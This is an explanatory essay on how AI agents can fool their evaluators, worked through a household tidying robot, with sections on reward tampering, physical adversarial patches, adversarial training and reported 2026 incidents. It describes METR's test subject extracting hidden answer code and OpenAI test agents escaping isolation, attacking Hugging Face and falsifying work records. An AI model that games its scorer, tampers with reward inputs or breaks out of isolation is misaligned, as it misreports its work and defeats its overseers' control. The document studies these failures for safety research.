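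Photographs of screens often show moiré patterns too, rippling stripes that appear when the screen's pixel grid overlaps with the camera's. Such disturbances don't always help the evaluator. The attack in *Moiré Attack (MA)* (2021) works by imitating these stripes, and people don't recognize them as an attack.

The linear example shows how much a planner can lose to the camera and still succeed. The original attacker shifted each value by 1/255 and gained 5.9. A robot that doesn't care whether anyone notices can start from a plain grey picture and turn every value with a positive weight up to full brightness and every other value down to black:

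150,528 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 753

Suppose the robot can't hold the tablet steady, so the pattern may land in any of a hundred positions. The best compromise pattern for those positions keeps about 8% of the gain, or 60. If blur and reflections then remove nine tenths of the contrast, the remaining gain is 6, as much as the attacker gained by editing the file. The random sensor noise considered earlier typically changes the score by only 0.08. These figures are only illustrative, because real networks don't respond in proportion to such large changes. But the robot has so much contrast to spare that imprecision alone is unlikely to stop it.

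A photograph of a tidy room loses even less because its content doesn't depend on fine detail. An evaluator might notice the tablet's edge or the stripes if its developers had trained it to look for them.

### When cheating with a screen pays

The "delusion box" that Ring and Orseau imagined in 2011 is a more extreme version of the tablet. It lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) writes the box as a function d from observations to observations, so if the environment sends o, the agent receives d(o).

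Ring and Orseau then asked when an agent that maximizes reward would use the box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it can expect without the box, where the maximum is 1. The expected rewards are

with the box: at least P

without the box: at most r·P + (1 − P)

The second line generously assumes that an agent gets the maximum reward if it has no box to use. Rearranging shows that the agent will certainly prefer the box once P, its probability that the box exists, exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is 67% if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and 95% if it earns 0.95. Good honest options delay the switch but don't prevent it, because the agent can become more certain by exploring. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward wouldn't consistently use the box.

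Their calculation leaves out the effort of using the box. In the earlier example, honest tidying was worth 0.95 after the penalty for effort. Suppose the photograph on the tablet scores 0.99, but fetching the tablet and holding it in place carries a penalty of 0.08. That leaves 0.91, so the robot tidies the room.

Now suppose the robot can fix the tablet in front of the lens once and leave it there for twenty days of tidying. The deduction for doing so falls to 0.004 per day, the trick is worth 0.986, and the robot uses it. Tools usually take much more effort to obtain than to reuse. A longer horizon therefore favours cheating with a tool even when the extra time adds no new states, provided that nobody takes the tool away and the agent optimizes its total score over the whole horizon.

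### Several sensors and a record of events

A tablet in front of one camera does not change the picture from a second camera across the room. With two cameras, a microphone and scales under the toy box, the robot would have to fool each sensor separately and make the results agree. If each of the four deceptions had an independent 90% chance of working, all four would work only 66% of the time. If any failure meant a score of zero, the robot's expected score from the trick would be less than 0.66 before counting the effort, and it would do better by tidying.

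The calculation holds only if the deceptions are independent. If all four sensors send their readings to one computer, an agent that can alter what the computer receives needs only one deception. Extra sensors therefore protect an evaluator much better against a robot with a tablet than against an agent that can reach the wires.

An evaluator can also use a record of events instead of a single final picture. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the delusion box as one case of tampering with a reward function's input. Its other examples include an agent that feeds its reward function fake observations of diamonds and, from real life, people who put on virtual-reality headsets. As remedies, the paper discusses history-based rewards, which depend on everything that has happened so far, and belief-based rewards, which depend on what the agent believes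 about the world.

In the living room, a history-based evaluator would receive the whole video. Tidying changes the picture gradually, whereas a tablet makes the mess vanish at once. To hide that sudden change, the robot would have to cover the lens before the recording began and play a video of an earlier, honest session. Even that would fail if the record included the robot's motor commands, because the commands for fetching a tablet don't match those for putting away toys.

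This protection requires the evaluator to judge a much larger input, and a learned network may make errors about long videos that it wouldn't make about single pictures. The agent must also be unable to alter the record.

A belief-based reward removes the motive for using the tablet. The robot put the tablet there, so it knows the toys are still on the floor and gets no reward for them. But developers would need a way to read the robot's beliefs, and the world models described in the previous section were sometimes badly wrong about where a plan had led.

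### An evaluator within reach

If a robot can change only the inputs to its evaluator R, and not R itself, its planner can't outscore an attacker who may submit any input. But if R runs on a computer in the robot's environment, R's parameters are part of the state of the world. By altering them, which an input-space attacker can't do, the robot could get a score that the original R would not have given any image.

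Demski and Garrabrant compare an agent in the real world with someone playing a video game. The player can affect the game only through the controller and observe it only through the screen. The agent has no such fixed channels, and the world it acts on contains everything that matters to it, including the agent itself. Suppose its programmers press a button whenever it does something they like. Taking control of the button will earn more reward than working out what the programmers want. The programmers could build a black box into the agent to issue the rewards, and even have it punish attempts to modify the box. Demski and Garrabrant think an agent that understands the situation would still be motivated to take control.

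*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how an idealized agent learns its goal. People send the agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can prove it wrong, because the reward has always been sent when something in the world satisfied them.

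One reply is to change how the agent uses the evaluator. The agent submits the expected outcome of each plan to its current evaluator, rather than predicting what score it will receive. The current evaluator then scores any plan to replace it, and there is no reason for that score to be high. Daniel Dewey proposed this design in 2011, and Demski and Garrabrant remark that it removes the problem of seizing the reward, which many other measures fail to do.

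The design deals with the tablet if the robot submits a description of the room it expects, because a good evaluator gives a low score to a room with toys on the floor and a tablet in front of the lens. If the robot instead submits the picture it expects the wall camera to take, the tablet works as well as before. The design also does nothing about errors the evaluator already makes. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that gets its standard of value from people may try to change those people, for example with a drug that makes them want only the drug.

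A second reply comes from Everitt and colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the feedback about a state comes from that same state, so a corrupted state can produce false feedback about its own value. This happens, for example, when a tablet is placed in front of a camera. If feedback about the state also comes from elsewhere, such as from a person who looks in from the hall, the agent can learn the state's correct value even though some of the feedback is false.

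### Whether to assume that an agent can do anything

A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* wondered whether developers must model an attacker as allowed to do anything, with a superintelligence "trying to optimize the universe" in mind. That assumption is a sensible precaution for such a system, because nobody can list in advance every action open to an agent much more capable than its designers. But it isn't evidence about what a particular agent can do. A robot arm bolted to a bench, with no network connection and only wooden blocks nearby, can't produce a photograph however well it plans.

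A robot's limited precision also protects an evaluator less when the robot can use tools made by people. An arm that places objects to the nearest centimetre can still hold up a display whose pixels a factory positioned to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, even though the robot could never build one itself. Much of the argument therefore depends on what people have left within the agent's reach, and a house contains many more useful objects than a test bench.

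Lack of access to the evaluator is a more serious obstacle. To compute an adversarial pattern, the robot needs the evaluator's parameters or many of its scores. The attacks on commercial image classifiers described earlier took about 800 queries. A robot that gets one score per ten-minute session would need more than five and a half days to collect that many scores, and somebody might notice what the camera was recording. But using the photograph of a tidy room requires no access to the evaluator. A capable agent may also find ways to get access.

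A broader set of actions also contains more good options, which may make the problem easier. If people have rated some of an agent's past behaviour, the agent could repeat whatever they rated best, and more possible actions give it more to choose from. This works only in similar circumstances, because the best way to tidy one room may be useless in another. Such an agent also differs from a planner, which picks the option with the highest expected score, wherever that option came from.

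A planner's choice depends on whether more actions raise the best honest score or the best dishonest one further. Suppose a longer arm lets the robot straighten the picture above the fireplace, so that honest tidying scores 0.98 after costs instead of 0.95. The one-day tablet trick, at 0.91, then falls further behind, but the twenty-day version, at 0.986, still scores slightly higher than honest tidying. Honest work can't improve beyond a perfectly tidy room, whereas a reward model with no upper limit on its scores might give a far higher score to some input that fools it.

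### Agents that attacked their tests in 2026

Software agents need physical tools less because they act by writing and running programs. The program that scores them often runs on a computer they can access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in June how much this access can distort a measurement.

METR was measuring the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. In METR's tests the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these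 attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, and the last is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Still, the first and last rows describe the same attempts, and an evaluator that accepted the cheating instead of rejecting it would have estimated a time horizon about 24 times as long.

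After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left on several of its informative long tasks. This suggests that the model cheated most consistently where honest work was hardest, as the fourth condition predicts. METR cautions, however, that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often models cheat.

A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on a set of cybersecurity problems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

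This kind of hacking began mostly with agents that had been given impossible problems by mistake. They could not solve these problems honestly, so even a laborious or unlikely trick had a better expected score than honest work. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists an impossible task among the conditions that favour such hacking, along with scoring only the final answer, giving agents a wide range of tools, and leaving harm to outsiders out of the score.

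Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't implemented any such check, and the answers would have passed. The agents had an input that would have fooled the scorer, but it seemed worthless to them because they were mistaken about what the scorer checked.

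A history-based evaluator is supposed to deter cheating. These agents believed they faced one, which kept them from simply submitting the answers, but also led them to investigate how to falsify the record and eventually to attack a company unrelated to the test. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small in scale, in about 7% of the records they examined.

The agents' cooperation also supports the first step of the argument. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own problems to gather information for the others. An estimate based on what one agent can reach may therefore be far too low for a thousand agents that can communicate.

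These findings are weakened because the three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. It is also unclear how the agents came to behave this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine, after such incidents, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

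None of these agents had to get anything past a camera, so their success is weak evidence of what a robot arm on a bench could do. A household robot is an intermediate case, because if its control computer shares a network with the computer that scores it, it may be able to change its score over the network without picking up the tablet.

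## How robust an evaluator must be if only reachable inputs count

Developers of a tidying robot could aim for an evaluator that correctly scores the pictures the robot can cause, and ignore the rest. The robot can cause only a tiny share of all possible pictures, and it gains nothing from errors on the others. Most robustness research has pursued a different goal, which is easier in some ways and harder in others.

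### Accuracy on what the agent can reach

Let S(A, H) be the set of states that an agent with action space A can bring about within a horizon of H steps. As before, O(s) is the picture that state s causes, R is the evaluator and V is the intended value. The evaluator meets the requirement with tolerance τ if

|R(O(s)) − V(s)| ≤ τ for every state s in S(A, H)

Such an evaluator limits how much true value a search can lose. Suppose the planner brings about the reachable state with the highest score, ignoring effort. That state's true value is at most τ below its score. Its score is at least as high as the score of the truly best state, and that score is at most τ below the best state's true value. The planner therefore loses at most 2τ of true value, however hard it searches. With τ = 0.05, the room ends up at most 0.10 worse than the best room the robot could have produced. As explained earlier,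 a low average error does not guarantee this.

The requirement applies to the camera as well as the network. If a room with toys hidden from the camera should score 0.15 and a tidy room that looks the same should score 0.95, any score for their shared picture is wrong by at least 0.40 for one of them, so no network can meet a tolerance below 0.40 for both rooms.

For some planners, a weaker requirement is enough. No bad reachable state can score higher than doing the task properly, after subtracting the effort each takes. If the network gives a messy room 0.60 when it should give 0.10, a robot that can get 0.95 by tidying has no reason to exploit the error. But the drawer experiments showed that this doesn't protect a robot that is still learning.

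### Small changes to known pictures

The usual standard of robustness starts from a collection of pictures x. It requires the evaluator to stay correct when an attacker adds any change δ that moves no pixel value by more than ε:

|R(x + δ) − V(x)| ≤ τ for every x in the collection and every such δ

Here V(x) is the value of what the unaltered picture shows. Developers train for this by repeatedly searching for the most damaging δ and updating the network to give the right answer for the altered picture.

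An evaluator can be correct within ε of every photograph in its collection and still fail on reachable inputs. Suppose the robot throws a blanket over the toys, which changes 5% of the picture's values by half their range. Each of those values moves about 16 times as far as a typical ε of 8/255 allows, and the network may give the resulting picture a score of 0.99.

An evaluator can also fail the usual standard and still be safe from the robot. It may misjudge many pictures that contain a faint computed pattern, but the robot can't produce that pattern by arranging furniture. Even patterns designed for printing can lose much of their effect once printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches pasted into image files cut one detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55, but the printed patches cut it only to 0.88.

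Requiring a classifier to be correct even on pictures that nothing will produce reduces its accuracy on ordinary ones. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, calls this loss a "robustness tax" in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). DensePure, a leading 2022 defence with mathematical guarantees against small changes, classified 84% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. Undefended networks had reached that level four years earlier, and by 2022 the best one scored 91%.

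### Eyeglasses, stickers and rectangles

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether training against small changes helps against attacks that someone could carry out physically. To simulate the patterned eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers described earlier, they pasted them into images. The attacker knew the defended network's parameters, and any wrong answer counted as a success.

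The small-change training gave little protection. The best of these networks recognized fewer than 40% of faces under strong versions of the eyeglass attack, which altered 6.5% of the pixels. It had also lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary faces. The best network recognized fewer than half of the stop signs with stickers. Wu and colleagues also tried randomized smoothing, in which the network classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and picks the most common answer. Its accuracy was slightly more than 60% on stop signs but less than 20% on faces.

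When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 4 out of 255, one of the trained face networks still got 84% right, compared with 2% for the original network. It had learned to resist the attack it was trained on, but that attack was too unlike a pair of glasses for the resistance to carry over.

Wu and colleagues then trained networks against an attacker who may place one rectangle anywhere in the picture and fill it with any pattern. They slid a plain grey rectangle across the image to find where the network's error was greatest, then optimized the pixels inside it. A network trained this way recognized over 90% of the stickered stop signs and all of the clean ones. The face network also resisted the glasses much better than the others had, although glasses aren't rectangular. The defender therefore needed to predict only that the object would cover a small area with large changes,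 not exactly what the object would be.

### Printed patches and printed clothes

These networks are old and small, and a more recent experiment on detectors complicates the result. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defended a person detector against a printed patch and two kinds of clothing covered in adversarial patterns that hide the wearer from the detector. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

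| Training | Patch | Clothing with a repeating pattern | Clothing with a camouflage pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Small changes to the whole image | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Small changes and patches together | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Nobody could make the small changes physically, but training on them helped far more against the clothing than training on patches did. Training on both worked best, partly because the patches were also broken into pieces and kept only where the detector was most sensitive.

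So Wu and colleagues' finding holds for some networks but not others. It held when Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on a detector of another design, where small-change training gave 0.0 and 0.1 against the two kinds of clothing. Most of these tests were digital, as in the earlier study, though the defended detector also found the wearer in most frames of four real videos.

### When impossible examples help

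Unrealistic attacks would be a convenient source of training examples, since realistic ones can take thousands of times as long to produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects a model against realistic attacks. For each task, they trained one model on unrealistic examples and another on realistic ones, then attacked both realistically. The table shows how often each model still answered correctly and how closely the two kinds of attack agreed in direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

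| Task | No extra training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked computers' network traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% | 0.89 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 0.92 |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% | 0.39 |

The unrealistic traffic examples all broke rules that real traffic must follow, such as the fixed relation between packets and bytes, but they still protected the model completely. Both attacks worked mainly by changing the same feature, the number of bytes sent through a port that such traffic often uses.

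For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. Both attacks pushed the model in similar directions, but synonym replacement produced a wider variety of examples, so training on misspellings helped only partly. For malware, the realistic attack moved programs in a different direction from the unrealistic one and roughly 2,000 times as far. An attack that followed many of the known rules for program features, but didn't guarantee a working program, was no better for training than one that ignored those rules.

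Using four times as many unrealistic examples brought no further improvement on text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if such examples don't help on a small scale, they never will. Three kinds of task are weak evidence for "never", but developers can compare directions before paying for a large training run. For the tidying robot, they could compare the directions in which a computed speckle and a hidden toy move the evaluator's internal representation of a picture. If the directions differ as much as they did for malware, training on speckle would probably not help with hidden toys.

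### Training on every feasible change and no others

To make a classifier robust on reachable inputs, developers can also train it on examples that an agent finds. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) does this for a part of a commercial antivirus product that reads reports of what a program does when it runs. A reinforcement-learning agent makes one feasible change to a report at a time, such as replacing a file name, and gets a reward of 1 if the classifier accepts the malware before the time limit.

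A classifier is robust with probability p, for a given set of changes and a given horizon, if the attacker's best policy gets an average reward of 1 − p. If that policy succeeds on 3% of programs, p is 97%. The definition doesn't refer to the size of a change or to inputs that no sequence of changes can produce.

After several rounds of attack and retraining, the attacker's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues recommend training on all feasible changes and only those, because training against a different set of attacks can make a model more vulnerable to the feasible ones.

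The defender has one advantage over an attacker, who needs a working program: the defender needs only the report such a program would generate. Editing reports directly took about 45 hours, whereas rebuilding and running every program would have taken about seven years. A robot's developers could similarly render rooms in a simulator instead of rearranging real ones, if the simulator reproduces the relevant errors.

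The phrase "best possible policy" is the weak point. A 0% success rate means that the trained attacker found nothing, so the third condition for an exploit failed, but it is weaker evidence about the other three conditions. Hardened Go programs also resisted the attackers they had trained against, then lost to new ones.

### Recognizing a cat and drawing the most cat-like image

If no developer can rule out every reachable error, it matters how many errors are tolerable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for a fairly tolerant standard in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote the essay shortly before he was due to join the AI developer Anthropic. It concerns an AI system's own motivations, which serve as the evaluator here because they determine which actions the system accepts.

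Carlsmith grants that training may leave a system with strange motivations that match human concepts only roughly. He compares this to image classifiers, which have adversarial examples that wouldn't fool people, yet still recognize most cats, including cats unlike those in training. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which agreed with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The difference is dangerous only if it matters in a situation that the second AI actually encounters and where it could do serious harm. On this view, safety depends on the environment and the AI's capabilities, much as the reachable-set requirement does.

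He then distinguishes recognizing a cat from producing the most cat-like image possible. Recognition can work with a slightly wrong concept because nothing is searching for its errors. Carlsmith thinks that following instructions safely resembles recognition, because the AI has to notice that an action would mean seizing power or resisting shutdown, and reject it. Optimizing the long-term future according to the AI's own values is more like producing the most cat-like image, and small errors in those values could be disastrous. Even an AI that looked for the most schmonest action might do something odd and still have no reason to take over the world.

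The comparison with classifiers is weaker than it looks, since networks from 2018 misclassified ordinary objects in most poses. Carlsmith says that he is not an expert on this evidence and that systems able to destroy the world must meet far higher standards than image models.

The distinction between recognizing and maximizing also depends on where the options come from. As with rare fooling inputs, a low error rate gives little protection against a long search. If a filter wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and the agent's goal leads it to 10,000 harmful plans that would each achieve more than any harmless one, about ten will pass and the agent will choose one. Carlsmith treats this as one of the two biggest problems for his approach, because people will want AI systems that pursue long-term goals on instruction. Such a goal gives the system a reason to look for ways around its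 own restrictions. He says nobody has given a good argument that slightly wrong motivations of this kind must fail catastrophically, but he doesn't claim to have proved that the tolerant standard suffices.

### Who has a reason to fool the helper

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* approaches the same question by looking at what each evaluator is used for. Many plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on a second system, the helper, to train or check it. FAR.AI rated the ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit its helper.

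| Plan | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Oversight by people assisted by AI | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplifying an imitator with copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

With a reward model, training directly increases the helper's score, so it can reward fooling the helper. A system that copies demonstrations gains little from fooling anything, but it can't get much better than the people it copies. In the amplification plan, a model answers hard questions by asking copies of itself easier ones. The model has good information about its own weaknesses but a strong incentive to avoid questions that would trigger them.

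An auditing tool inspects the main system without training it, so the system gets few chances to learn what fools the tool. The system still has some incentive to fool it, because developers who have spent heavily on a system will usually adjust the training after a failed audit, run the audit again, and keep whichever version passes.

FAR.AI describes the ratings as subjective. They roughly match the results of the experiments with robots and language models described earlier. The low rating for auditing tools looks less justified now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their scorer worked.

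FAR.AI's standard also tolerates minor exploits. It would count robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if someone could always trick them into giving up 10% more in a trade. In one example, stickers on road signs make a self-driving car circle the block for a reward of 3, when arriving earns 1 and crashing earns -10, so the flaw is a nuisance but doesn't make crashing attractive. Even so, in 2023 the researchers gave only a 20% chance of meeting this standard before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance of meeting it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never meeting it.

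They therefore preferred safety plans that still work when a helper has errors. Developers could keep the main system from querying its auditors, or use several very different helpers so that one exploit is unlikely to fool them all. Developers could also periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it against the latest helper. The helper then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick.

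Carlsmith and FAR.AI disagree less than their tone suggests. In Carlsmith's example, nothing selects the cats for fooling the classifier, whereas the systems with a high rating in the table train on their helper's score. The error rate that developers can accept depends on how strongly something selects for the errors.

### A guarantee for one agent at a time

The reachable set grows as the agent improves, which is a difficulty for both positions. If a stronger agent has every action of a weaker one and at least as many steps, it can reach everything the weaker one can, provided that standing still is an option. A guarantee for the stronger agent therefore covers the weaker one, but not necessarily the other way around. Unless somebody changes the evaluator, the largest error within reach can only stay the same or rise as the agent improves.

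*PBCAT* shows that robustness to one physical attack can fail against another. Its detector trained only on patches became almost useless once the attacker printed a shirt instead of a square. Training on larger patches didn't help. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of the training patches, the score fell from 78.3 to 63.4 against the patch attack and from 50.8 to 24.6 against the repeating pattern. They suspect that a large patch hides too much of the person for the detector to learn anything. Attackers also improve without new equipment. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that printed patches optimized on two detectors also work on others.

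Yudkowsky and Soares make a general form of this objection, arguing that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike its training because greater intelligence gives it more options. Carlsmith replies that the change from training needn't be large. Developers could increase a system's capability only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at that fixed level before giving it more freedom.

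If only reachable inputs count, the evaluator has to be tested again for every stronger agent, instead of being given one permanent guarantee. Each test needs an attacker that has the same tools as the agent and searches about as well, and *How to Train your Antivirus* recommends training that attacker from scratch each time. Such a test seems feasible for a robot arm in a simulated living room. For an agent that can write software or cooperate with a thousand copies of itself, developers may not be able to list the actions the attacker should have. Carlsmith is hopeful mainly about systems of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the same approach for a superintelligence.
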